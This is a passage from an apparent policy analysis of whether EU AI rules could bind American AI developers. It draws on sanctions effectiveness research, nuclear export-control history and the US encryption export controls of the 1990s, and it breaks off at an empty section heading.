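Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that sanctions lost their coercive effect once leaders had made nuclear weapons an overriding goal, as in India and Pakistan, although denying them components probably delayed the programmes by years. Sanctions generally succeed more often against democracies (47 per cent) than against autocracies (28 per cent), but none of the six attempts to weaken a democracy's military potential succeeded. Those six involved only India, Pakistan and Ukraine, so they are a weak basis for predicting what would happen with the United States.

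Robert Pape, a political scientist, thinks even the overall success rate is far too high. The book's second edition counted 40 successes in 115 cases, but Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, accepted only five. By his count, the direct or indirect use of force settled 18 of the others, eight lacked evidence that the target had made the concession, six did not involve economic sanctions, and three were indeterminate. That leaves a success rate of about 4 per cent. Pape argues that sanctions fail because nationalism makes people willing to bear hardship, modern states can find substitutes for lost goods, and unpopular rulers can shift the burden onto their opponents.

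Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the book's co-authors, replied that the study had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it on their own. Pape held to his original conclusion in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). Baldwin, another political scientist, explored the possibility that the two sides in the wider sanctions debate were talking about different things, which seems right. The study by Hufbauer and colleagues is useful to a president who has an army and wants to know whether sanctions would help. Pape's question about sanctions acting alone is more relevant to the EU, which will not back an AI rule with military force against the United States.

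Pape's figure also has a limit. Pape separates economic sanctions, which aim to change political behaviour, from trade wars, which aim at better terms of trade, and accepts that economic pressure can be useful in purely economic disputes. For Pape, an American threat against China over human rights is a sanction, while a threat over copyright is part of a trade war. A European rule on AI testing fits neither category well, because it is not meant to enrich Europe and does not require Washington to change its foreign policy or form of government.

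### Allies and adversaries

Hufbauer and colleagues' figures fit Drezner's prediction that allies concede more than adversaries. Sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases where earlier relations were cordial, 33 per cent where they were neutral and 19 per cent where they were antagonistic. Seven of the nine successes against antagonistic targets involved military force or the threat of it.

Two of the successes against friendly countries are some evidence against the refusal claim. In 1956, Britain and France invaded Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. The United States threatened to provoke a sterling crisis by denying Britain credit, and Britain abandoned the operation. In the early 1990s, China froze imports from France over French arms sales to Taiwan. France stopped the sales, although its economy was about three times the size of China's. This is probably the closest case in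 the data to market leverage, since China used access to its customers to change the security-related conduct of a richer country. But the sales were mainly commercial for France, and giving up some arms exports is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up part of its own military lead.

The 46 per cent probably overstates what Europe could expect, because governments choose when to make threats. In Drezner's model, a sender threatens an ally only if a breakdown would hurt the ally far more than the sender. The cases with friendly targets are therefore mostly ones where the sender already had a large advantage. If losing American models would hurt Europe about as much as losing European customers would hurt the United States, Drezner's theory predicts that Europe will make no threat.

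### Threats that never enter the record

Eleven of the 174 cases ended with a threat and no sanctions, and nine of those succeeded. Hufbauer and colleagues call them "easy victories" over targets that were probably inclined to give way anyway. Without the threat-only cases, the overall success rate falls from 34 to about 32 per cent.

Drezner argued that targets that expect to give way do so early. If so, most successful coercion should end at the threat stage, but only nine of the 70 successes in Hufbauer and colleagues' data did. Either the theory is wrong or the data miss most successful threats. The second is quite plausible, because Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked threats that governments made privately and never carried out.

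As a hypothetical example, suppose a threat would work in 60 of 100 disputes, but in 50 of those 60 both sides see this and settle privately. Scholars then see only the other 50 disputes, with 10 successes, and record a success rate of 20 per cent when the true rate is 60 per cent. But governments also avoid threats they expect to fail. If there were another 200 disputes in which nobody made a threat because it would have been hopeless, the true rate would be 60 in 300, or 20 per cent. Selection can therefore make the recorded rate too low or, with still more hopeless cases, too high. For security aims, the missing hopeless cases may well outnumber the missing successes, since few governments ask a great power to give up a weapon it considers essential.

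Researchers built the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset partly to address this problem. It covers 1945 to 2005 and includes threats that the sender never carried out. The lecture notes *Sanctions Effectiveness* report that Bapat and colleagues count a case as a success if the target gave in at least partly or the two sides negotiated a settlement. By that definition, between 40.8 and 56.3 per cent of cases succeed.

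That is well above the 34 per cent of Hufbauer and colleagues, but the comparison is rough. In a negotiated settlement, the sender may have conceded as much as the target, so some scholars exclude such cases. The dataset also includes disputes over trade practices and the environment, where demands are often easier to meet. The higher rate is a reason to doubt the claim that sanctions never work, but it combines all aims, so it doesn't measure how often threats succeed against security aims.

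The dataset still includes only threats that somebody noticed. When a company changes its product to comply with a European law and keeps selling, sanctions scholars don't record a case. These statistics therefore miss most of the Brussels effect, if it happens.

### From sanctions to AI rules

Some differences between AI rules and sanctions favour Europe. For example, sanctions usually single out a state, which can unite its people behind the government. Mussolini answered the League of Nations' sanctions in 1935 by appealing to Italian discipline and sacrifice. The AI Act binds European and Chinese developers as well as American ones, so it gives less cause for national defiance. This advantage is weaker for the duties on the most capable models, because most of the affected companies are American and Washington can call a general rule an attack on its industry.

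The AI Act also gives a developer a clear way to keep its customers, whereas governments under sanctions often face several demands, some unstated or changing. Djankov and Su (2024), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions*, studied 30 years of sanctions and found them effective only when the goal was "well-measured". If that also holds for regulation, Europe should do better with duties that are easy to check, such as publishing a summary of training content, than with a general duty to mitigate systemic risk.

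Other differences make success less likely for Europe. The sender's economy was larger than the target's in all but 16 cases, and more than ten times as large in 80 per cent of cases. The EU's economy is smaller than the US economy. Senders still succeeded about a third of the time when the ratio was below ten, but mostly through control of finance or a strategic commodity. Closing one's own market is also an unusual method. When senders restricted trade in only one direction, they blocked exports 50 times and imports 16 times.

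The size of the loss also matters. Excluding Iraq, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of its national product, while failed ones cost 1.6 per cent. The hypothetical €60 billion of European profit in the bargaining model, which a developer would earn over several years, is about 0.2 per cent of one year's American GDP. That is far below the average loss from even failed sanctions, but it could be very serious for a developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe.

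Who makes the decision is therefore crucial. Sanctions scholars score what governments do, but a European rule first affects the developer, which can comply without asking Washington. As long as the developer decides, a state's reluctance to give way on security is of little use in predicting the outcome. Once the US government takes over the dispute, the sanctions record, which is discouraging for Europe, becomes much more relevant.

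The numbers give fairly good support to a narrow form of the refusal claim, that a state seldom gives up something it already considers vital to its security because of economic pressure alone. A success rate of 10 to 15 per cent seems a reasonable starting estimate for such cases, but it comes from only 15 observations, and judging a few of them differently would change it a lot. Even the full statistical models of Hufbauer and colleagues, which include the aim, the cost and prior relations, account for only 15 to 24 per cent of the variation between success and failure.

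The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that states and their companies would abandon a market rather than obey its AI rules. The countries that sanctioned India wanted it to forgo nuclear weapons, while the AI Act requires developers to test their models, document them and report serious incidents. A government might refuse the first kind of demand despite almost any economic loss and still let its companies meet the second. The sanctions data can't show how much of a military lead a state would give up to keep access to a market, because nobody has scored cases by how much military capability the target would have lost by complying.

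## The nuclear record: what suppliers gave up, and what they did not

Nuclear history comes closer than the sanctions data to showing how much trade governments will give up for a security aim. Since 1945 governments have repeatedly had to choose between selling nuclear technology and keeping it out of foreign weapons programmes. Most of these choices test the control claim, because the supplier was deciding what a customer could have and on what terms. One dispute, over American warships in New Zealand's harbours, comes close to testing the refusal claim.

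### From secrecy to sales

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred American officials from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country, in order to keep an American monopoly on the bomb. It made no exception for Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb project and whose prime minister had Roosevelt's promise that cooperation would continue. The Act sacrificed almost no trade, since nobody was selling reactors in 1946, but it did more damage to relations with Britain, which built its own bomb, tested it in 1952, and regained full cooperation with the United States on weapons only in 1958. The Act shows that Congress was willing to put control above an ally's interests, but not whether it would have put control above a market.

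The monopoly did not last. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019), which draws on twenty archives, describes how Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden learned to build reactors and were quite willing to sell them. American officials concluded that they could influence this trade only by joining it. In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, which offered nuclear assistance to countries that promised not to use it for weapons, and in 1954 Congress rewrote the Act to allow exports. The Soviet Union soon started a similar programme.

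India made good use of the competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. Homi Bhabha, who ran its atomic energy commission, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955, just as the Americans were arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials then kept Washington guessing about what the Soviets had offered. By Gheorghe's account, India obtained better technology, financing and terms of use from the United States than Moscow would have given it. The United States also supplied heavy water for a Canadian research reactor, although American analysts admitted that India might have been able to buy it elsewhere.

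India later used that reactor to make plutonium, which it separated from the spent fuel with technology that came from the United States. This separation, called reprocessing, and enrichment, which concentrates the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, are the most sensitive parts of the nuclear trade because either can produce the explosive material for a bomb. The United States had kept India as a customer but lost control of how India used what it supplied, and in May 1974 India tested a nuclear device.

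### Europe inspects itself

The 1958 agreement between the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is an early case of a supplier relaxing a security rule to sell to a large market. The six countries that had founded the Common Market set up Euratom to develop nuclear power together. The joint programme was to build about 1,000 megawatts of American-designed reactors in Europe, with American loans of up to $135 million. Britain was competing for the same customers and had already sold a reactor to Italy.

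American agreements normally gave the United States the right to inspect what it had supplied, but Euratom wanted to use its own inspectors. The two sides settled on what *Letter From Secretary of State Dulles* calls a compromise, in which Euratom would run the inspections and American officials would consult with it about how well they worked. Euratom's *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958) followed in November. Sterling Cole, the head of the new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought his agency should do the inspections. The State Department answered that Europe's ties to NATO and American support for European unity justified an exception for Euratom.

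Washington did not think this concession sacrificed much security for the sake of sales. The *Briefing Paper Prepared in the Department of State* argued that unilateral American inspections had "very little validity in fact", because the United States was unable or unwilling to police them properly. In the bargaining model's terms, the concession gave up almost nothing of strategic value, and the United States gained considerably in return. Although European utilities bought fewer reactors under the programme than planned, American designs became standard in much of western Europe.

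### Suppliers close ranks

India's test convinced Washington and Moscow that the trade had become dangerous. In 1975 they brought the main exporters together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France and West Germany resisted and joined only after both superpowers pressed them. Members agreed not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that did not have them, and to require inspections if such a sale took place, but they continued to sell reactors.

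South Korea was one of the first buyers affected by the change. It had arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, and American intelligence thought it could have a nuclear weapon within ten years. Gheorghe reports that France agreed to drop the sale if compensated. Canada threatened to withhold reactors that South Korea wanted, and the United States threatened to stop financing the reactors it had sold there and to end all nuclear trade with the country. South Korea began to back down in January 1976, a retreat that Hufbauer and colleagues count as a success for American pressure. The American threat put a large business at risk for the sake of control, but it worked, so the United States never had to give the business up.

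Pakistan also contracted to buy French reprocessing technology. France withdrew from the sale in 1978 under American pressure and amid its own doubts about Pakistan's intentions. Pakistan still built a bomb by enriching uranium, partly with smuggled technology.

West Germany did the opposite in 1975, when it agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors together with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The American company Westinghouse was already building Brazil's first power reactor, but Washington would not let it offer that technology, so American industry lost what looked like one of the largest nuclear contracts in the world. In 1977 President Carter pressed the West German government to cancel the deal. It refused, but promised not to sell reprocessing plants in future. Brazil eventually ran short of money and finished only one of the eight reactors, some 25 years after the deal.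 So the United States gave up a big order for security reasons but gained little security, because a rival supplier took the order.

American manufacturers dominated reactor exports until the early 1970s, then lost much of the market to French and West German companies. Security restrictions on exports probably explain part of the loss, but it is hard to say how much. The decline began before Congress tightened the law in 1978. Iran, for example, ordered reactors from West Germany and France in the mid-1970s. In 1974 the United States had stopped accepting new orders for enriched uranium because its plants had no spare capacity, which made American reactors a riskier purchase. European companies had also learned to build American-type reactors, in some cases under American licences.

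### Euratom holds out

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 imposed new conditions on existing customers. Greenberg (2019) traces the history of these conditions in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*. Before 1978, American officials had approved foreign requests to reprocess American-supplied fuel almost automatically. Under the Act, every cooperation agreement had to give the United States a right of consent before the customer reprocessed such fuel or transferred it to a third country. When the US government considered a request, it had to give the most weight to whether it would learn of any diversion well before the customer could build a bomb. The U.S. Code's *Renegotiation of agreements for cooperation* also required the president to immediately begin a programme to renegotiate agreements already in force.

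Euratom's existing agreement contained no such right of consent over reprocessing, and Euratom did not want to add one. Its members included France and Britain, which had nuclear weapons and ran large reprocessing businesses. The Act gave Euratom a two-year grace period. After that, supplies could continue only if the president determined each year that ending cooperation would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security.

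Carter explained this to Congress in 1980, after the two sides had held two rounds of talks and scheduled a third. In an early renewal letter, Reagan reported progress in clarifying the issues and promised more talks. Reagan in 1986, Bush in 1992 and later Clinton renewed the waiver in nearly identical words, writing that stopping supplies would destroy any chance of progress in the talks and cause serious problems in relations with Europe generally. Presidents signed sixteen consecutive waivers from 1980 to 1995.

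The letters do not mention reactor or fuel sales, but this is weak evidence that sales were unimportant. The law allowed a waiver only on grounds of security and non-proliferation, so even a president who cared mainly about exports would have had to cite those grounds.

The United States and Euratom signed a new agreement in November 1995, before the old one ran out at the end of the year. It let Euratom reprocess American-supplied fuel for thirty years at any plant Euratom designated. According to Greenberg, it gave up "the last fig leaf" of American consent rights. Greenberg is a critic of this policy and thinks it broke the spirit of the 1978 Act and possibly its letter. But the agreements themselves show that the United States was loosening its control. Sweden and Norway received long-term consent in 1984 for reprocessing at two plants in Britain and France. Japan's 1987 agreement allowed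 reprocessing in Japan itself, including at plants that did not exist yet. The Defense Department and the US nuclear regulator opposed the Japanese agreement, and a Senate resolution to block it failed by 53 votes to 30.

Euratom is the closest case in the nuclear record of a large market holding out against a supplier's security demand, and it succeeded partly because of its own industry. By the 1980s western Europe could enrich uranium, reprocess fuel and build reactors itself, and could buy enriched uranium from the Soviet Union, so an American cut-off would have been expensive but survivable. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) recommends a similar fallback for AI, in which European countries keep the computing power, data and engineers needed to build a "good enough" model quickly if they lose access to the best ones. Europe does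 not have that fallback yet, so it would negotiate over AI from a weaker position than Euratom did.

The security stakes were also modest. Few Americans feared that Belgium or the Netherlands would divert plutonium to a bomb. All the Euratom members without nuclear weapons had accepted IAEA inspections, and the two with nuclear weapons already had as much plutonium as they wanted. Washington was therefore giving up a right it would rarely have used against these customers. It worried mainly about the example the exception set for others.

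The waivers also illustrate the EU's difficulty in carrying out a threat that would hurt both sides. Congress had set a date for exclusion in law, but four presidents declined to enforce it.

### India and Saudi Arabia

The United States treated India very differently from Europe under the same law. It had agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for the Tarapur power station near Bombay. The 1978 Act required inspections of all nuclear facilities in countries without recognised nuclear weapons, and India refused them. Carter pushed one last shipment through Congress in 1980, and in 1982 the United States agreed to let France supply the fuel instead. The United States gave up the sale and a good deal of Indian goodwill to uphold a principle it was waiving for Europe.

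In 2008 the United States reversed its position and urged the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the requirement to accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. The group agreed, although India had neither accepted those inspections nor given up its weapons. American officials now wanted India as a partner against a rising China, and its plans for nuclear power promised large orders. Because the United States had both strategic and commercial reasons to support the exemption, we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

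In 2010 India passed a law that exposed suppliers of nuclear equipment to claims after an accident, and for more than a decade American manufacturers sold India no reactors. A large market had set a rule for foreign companies, and these companies stayed away rather than accept it. But they did so because they risked ruinous damages, not because of a strategic advantage. Russia's state-owned supplier, backed by its government, continued to build reactors in India.

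The United States again adjusted its terms to the customer in the agreement it signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026. Congress has generally wanted buyers to renounce enrichment and reprocessing and to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access to nuclear sites. The United Arab Emirates agreed to both in 2009. The new agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to do either (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*), even though the country's crown prince has threatened to build nuclear weapons if Iran does.

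The agreement provides for a two-year study of whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. If the study finds that it does, one option is an American-built and American-operated plant, although the United States has never before supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement. If not, Saudi Arabia may reportedly pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years. The Arms Control Association (2026) found that the text would permit enrichment up to 20 per cent, well above what most power reactors need. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor that it was "just not true" that the agreement grants enrichment, which is correct in the narrow sense that the study comes first.

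A separate agreement gives the IAEA some extra access, but only at sites connected with the American deal. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, objects that inspectors would have no authority to visit undeclared sites, where covert work would most likely happen (FDD, 2026).

In return, the United States expects what the Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) calls a "multi-billion-dollar partnership". It also expects a greater say over the Saudi programme, which the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) lists among the American benefits. A buyer that can turn to other suppliers is well placed to ask for looser terms, and if the United States refused them, another supplier might build the plants with fewer inspections.

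President Trump has added the condition that Saudi Arabia recognise Israel by joining the Abraham Accords. The text sent to Congress does not contain this condition, but ABC News' *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026) reported in August that the administration still insisted on it. In early December AGSI expected the agreement to enter into force within the month. If Trump keeps to the condition and Saudi Arabia refuses, the United States will give up the sales for a diplomatic aim that has little to do with nuclear weapons.

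### New Zealand's harbours

In all these cases the supplier set the rule, but in New Zealand the host country set one for the United States. New Zealand's Labour government, elected in July 1984, had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried them, so that an enemy could not tell which ships were nuclear-armed. The two policies would conflict if anyone asked whether a visiting ship carried nuclear weapons.

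Early in 1985 the United States asked to send the *Buchanan*, an old, conventionally powered destroyer that could fire nuclear depth charges, to New Zealand. New Zealand's government could not be sure that the ship carried no nuclear weapons, and refused the visit. Washington cancelled joint exercises, cut back the intelligence it shared, and in August 1986 suspended its obligation to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, the alliance treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States. New Zealand wrote its ban on nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships into law in 1987. No American warship visited again until November 2016.

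This fits the refusal claim well. A foreign jurisdiction required compliance with a rule in exchange for access, and the United States saw a military disadvantage in obeying it. The United States gave up the access although nothing in American law prevented it from complying. Disclosure for one ageing destroyer would have done very little harm. American officials feared the precedent more, as Drezner's theory would predict, because if New Zealand got an answer, Japan and the NATO allies could ask the same question.

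However, New Zealand's ports mattered little to the US Navy, and trade between the two countries continued without sanctions, so the US lost little by refusing. The case is evidence that a great power will give up access to a small host country to protect a military secret, but it is much weaker evidence of what that power would do if the host were as important as the European market.

Japan is a better guide to what happens when access is very valuable. It hosted some of the most important American bases in the world, and since 1967 its declared policy had been not to allow nuclear weapons into the country. This did not lead to a crisis like the one with New Zealand, because American ships kept calling and the Japanese government did not press the question of whether they carried nuclear weapons. In 2010 a panel appointed by Japan's foreign ministry concluded that the two governments had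 had a tacit understanding that let nuclear-armed ships visit without prior consultation. Both governments preferred a rule that Japan did not enforce. The EU's AI rules could also fail by going unenforced, which would be less dramatic than American AI companies withdrawing, and perhaps more likely.

The New Zealand dispute also outlasted much of its original cause. In September 1991 President Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off American surface ships, which left most of them with no nuclear weapons to conceal. But New Zealand still banned nuclear-powered ships and Washington disliked the precedent, so American naval visits did not resume for another 25 years.

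The United States once accepted outside inspection of its own nuclear industry. During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their companies but not American ones. In 1967, President Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. Excluding military sites made foreign inspection acceptable to Washington. The AI Act's military exclusion doesn't separate civil from military uses as clearly for general-purpose models.

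### Why states supply nuclear technology

In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. States mostly signed them for strategic reasons, such as strengthening an ally, winning over the enemy of an enemy, or, for democracies, supporting another democracy. Fuhrmann found very little evidence that concern about the spread of nuclear weapons explains who gets help.

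*Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) studied sensitive assistance, meaning help that directly advances a nuclear weapons programme. The supplier's strategic position had the most influence on whether it gave such help, and the data did not support economic explanations. Kroenig argues that a state is more willing to help another country get the bomb if it has no prospect of projecting military power there, because it then has less freedom of action to lose.

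Both studies appear to support the critics of market leverage, because strategy predicted what governments did with nuclear technology and money did not. But governments had strategic reasons to supply the technology as well as to withhold it. A government that sells reactors to strengthen its ties with an ally has a strategic reason to keep that ally as a customer, and the same could be true of American AI in Europe. The studies also explain which countries received help, not how much a supplier would bend its terms to keep a customer.

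Gheorghe addresses that second question and gives commerce a larger role. In this theory, suppliers compete for market share, and the more suppliers there are, the more easily a buyer can play them off against each other to get better terms, including looser conditions of use. Only the great powers can stop this, by forcing suppliers into a cartel, and they succeed only when their own rivalry is mild. The timing of proliferation fits the theory. Seven of the ten countries that built nuclear weapons did so by 1974, while rivalry was intense and the market was open. Two more followed between 1975 and 1990. After that, North Korea joined the group and South Africa left it.

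The fit is only suggestive, because there are just three periods to compare and other things changed along with the market. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, for example, and the countries with the strongest reasons to want a bomb may have built theirs first. Gheorghe also assumes that suppliers want market share above all, whereas Kroenig tested economic motives and found no evidence for them. The two views can be partly reconciled, since strategy may decide whether a government will deal with a country at all, while competition decides how strict it can be with those it does deal with.

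If this is right, great-power rivalry gave customers more leverage in the nuclear trade, because each superpower feared losing business to the other. That complicates the critics' argument that rivalry between the United States and China will make Washington less patient with foreign customers for AI. Gheorghe's *Market of Doom* warns that these conditions are returning as power spreads among more states. Europe might then get better terms for AI by pointing to Chinese models, as India got better nuclear terms by inviting Soviet leaders to visit.

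That depends on having another supplier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared the nuclear and AI supply chains and found AI's more concentrated. Each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three companies. The comparison is about equipment, and Europe has more choice among finished AI models, but a government that controls the equipment can limit how many competing models there are.

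### How far the analogy goes

The table leaves out the disputes with South Korea and Pakistan, in which France gave up a sale mainly to serve an American aim.

| Episode | Who set the rule | Sale or access at stake | What the supplier did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, 1946 | United States | Wartime cooperation, almost no sales | Ended cooperation |
| Euratom, 1958 | United States | Reactors for six countries | Relaxed the rule |
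| Brazil, 1975 | United States | Up to eight reactors | Gave up the order; West Germany took it |
| Euratom, 1980–1995 | United States | Nuclear trade with western Europe | Waived the rule, then dropped it |
| India, 1982 | United States | Fuel for one power station | Gave up the sale; France took it |
| India, 2008 | Suppliers' cartel | A large planned reactor programme | Waived the rule |
| Saudi Arabia, 2026 | United States | A multi-billion-dollar programme | Relaxed its usual terms |
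| New Zealand, 1985 | New Zealand | Access to minor ports | Gave up access |

The cases in the table give the control claim only moderate support. The United States insisted on its rules when there was little to sell or the customer seemed unreliable, and relaxed them for large or friendly customers. Brazil is the main exception, since the order was big and Washington still refused. The table can't separate the influence of the market from that of the alliance, because there are so few cases and large customers were often friendly ones. Europe would benefit from both, although its alliance with the United States is under more strain now than in 1980.

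The second column matters most for the refusal claim. In seven of the eight rows, the buyer was resisting someone else's rule, and for the supplier, giving way meant selling more freely. A developer that gives way to the AI Act instead accepts a foreign regulator's supervision of how it builds its own product. A government may find that kind of concession intolerable even if it finds the first kind easy. Only the New Zealand row involves a concession of the second kind, and the United States refused to make it.

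Weapons and reactors were also separate products under separate rules. Many governments sold power reactors throughout the Cold War, but none offered finished bombs for sale. Security and trade conflicted mostly over enrichment and reprocessing, and after 1975 suppliers could restrict those two technologies and keep selling the rest. AI has no such boundary, because the same trained model can write software for a European bank and help an army plan operations. A rule for the commercial product is therefore more likely to affect the military one.

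The most important difference between nuclear weapons and frontier AI is who pays for them. Taxpayers funded the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, and the arsenal that followed, and neither relied on customers' money. The United States could have lost every reactor sale and still built as many warheads, so when a president gave up an export for security reasons, the country lost income and influence but none of its military lead. Frontier AI depends on customers, so refusing to sell to a large market could slow the programme that the refusal is supposed to protect. The nuclear record doesn't include this risk, so it makes refusal look less harmful to the supplier than it would be for AI. It would become a better guide if the US government began to pay for the largest training runs itself.

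## The encryption record: how commerce lost and then regained its weight

Encryption software resembles frontier AI more closely than nuclear reactors do, because private companies built it for ordinary customers and American technology companies made about half their sales abroad. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the US government restricted encryption exports because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading other countries' messages. The government lifted most of these restrictions between 1996 and 2000, although the agencies still wanted to read those messages.

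### Software on the munitions list

After the Second World War, hardly anyone except governments and armed forces bought serious encryption equipment, so American law treated it as a weapon. It was on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, and exporters needed State Department approval. Civilian goods with military uses were on a separate list, which the Commerce Department ran under milder rules.

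The choice of list mattered a great deal to companies. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress had requested, compares the two. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days, and a judge could review its decision. It also had to consider foreign availability, meaning whether suppliers beyond the reach of American controls offered comparable products. The State Department had no deadline, could refuse on general grounds of national interest, and could ignore foreign availability, and no court could review its decision. One company waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although officials had told it that approval would be a formality.

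According to the National Research Council, the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad. They also forced companies to show their products to the government, which could then influence what the companies developed. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, held much of that influence.

### What a longer key buys

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an eavesdropper who can only try them all. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. The table shows how long that computer would have needed to try every key.

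| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years |

On average, an eavesdropper finds the key after trying half of the possible keys. A government could also have bought a thousand computers like the student's for $83 million and tried every 56-bit key in under three years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a special-purpose machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. But a billion of the student's computers would have needed nearly a million times the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

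Even weak encryption was a nuisance to the intelligence agencies. As Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain, interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording, and encryption interferes with that choice. They think that 40-bit encryption on just a few per cent of the world's traffic would have been a formidable barrier. This helps to explain why the government restricted encryption that it could break. (Both authors worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, which had an interest in freer exports.)

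### One weak version for everybody

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed that mass-market software could move to the milder list if it used one of two RSA algorithms with a key of no more than 40 bits. The National Research Council looked for a technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit, found none, and concluded that the limit was most likely a political compromise.

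Companies could now sell a version with weak encryption abroad and one with strong encryption at home. Netscape's web browser came with 128-bit encryption in the boxed version for American shops, but only 40-bit encryption in the version that anyone could download. Because downloading was much easier, far more Americans used the weak version. Microsoft shipped one of its Windows operating systems worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace the module with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many would not bother.

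Writing a second version of a program cost relatively little. Most of the expense came from marketing, supporting and maintaining both versions. Diffie and Landau add that the two versions usually had to work together, and that foreign customers could tell from the stronger American version that they were getting second best. Many companies therefore sold everybody the version they could export.

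This is the de facto Brussels effect with Washington as the regulator. A rule about foreign sales determined what Americans bought, because *F*, the cost of keeping a separate version, was higher than the technology alone would suggest. The FBI told the National Research Council that export controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States. Diffie and Landau argue that by then the government used the controls at least as much for their effect at home as abroad. The episode is a reason to doubt that AI companies will make separate versions of a product whenever the engineering is cheap.

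### The Clipper chip and key recovery

The government also offered strong encryption on condition that it could obtain the keys. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which had an 80-bit key. Federal agencies would hold a copy of each key in two parts, which investigators with legal authority could combine. The government adopted the design as an official standard, but few customers wanted it. Foreign buyers had especially little reason to pay for a device whose keys the U.S. government held.

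In 1996 a National Research Council committee concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances, and so many were former officials that critics of the government had expected the committee to support the existing policy. It recommended letting companies easily export products with the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard, and relaxing the other controls gradually without abolishing them.

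At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list. The department's export licensing agency, the Bureau of Export Administration, put the move into effect with *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). The transfer would normally have required officials to consider whether comparable products were available abroad. But Clinton's executive order exempted encryption from that requirement, stating that encryption exports could harm national security even if foreign equivalents existed.

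The new rules favoured "key recovery", a new name for arrangements that let someone other than the user obtain the key. Companies could export products with key recovery at any strength after a single government review. For two years they could also export 56-bit products without it, if they promised to develop key recovery in the meantime. The administration gave up the plan before the two years were over. In September 1998 it let companies export 56-bit products more freely, but by then customers around the world wanted 128 bits.

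Clinton's order states the control claim about as directly as any government has. He kept the export controls even though he accepted that foreign companies might take the sales.

### Source code in court

Controls on software also ran into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the early 1990s Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case. Meanwhile, MIT's university press printed PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book in a typeface that a computer could easily scan. The government did not try to stop the book, and maintained that it controlled source code only in electronic form.

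Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish the code of a new encryption method electronically without an export licence. He won in the district court and again in 1999 before three judges of the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but new export rules came out first, and the government persuaded the court that they had made the case moot. Other courts had sided with the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes the conflicting rulings, which the Supreme Court never had to resolve.

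### What the controls cost American companies

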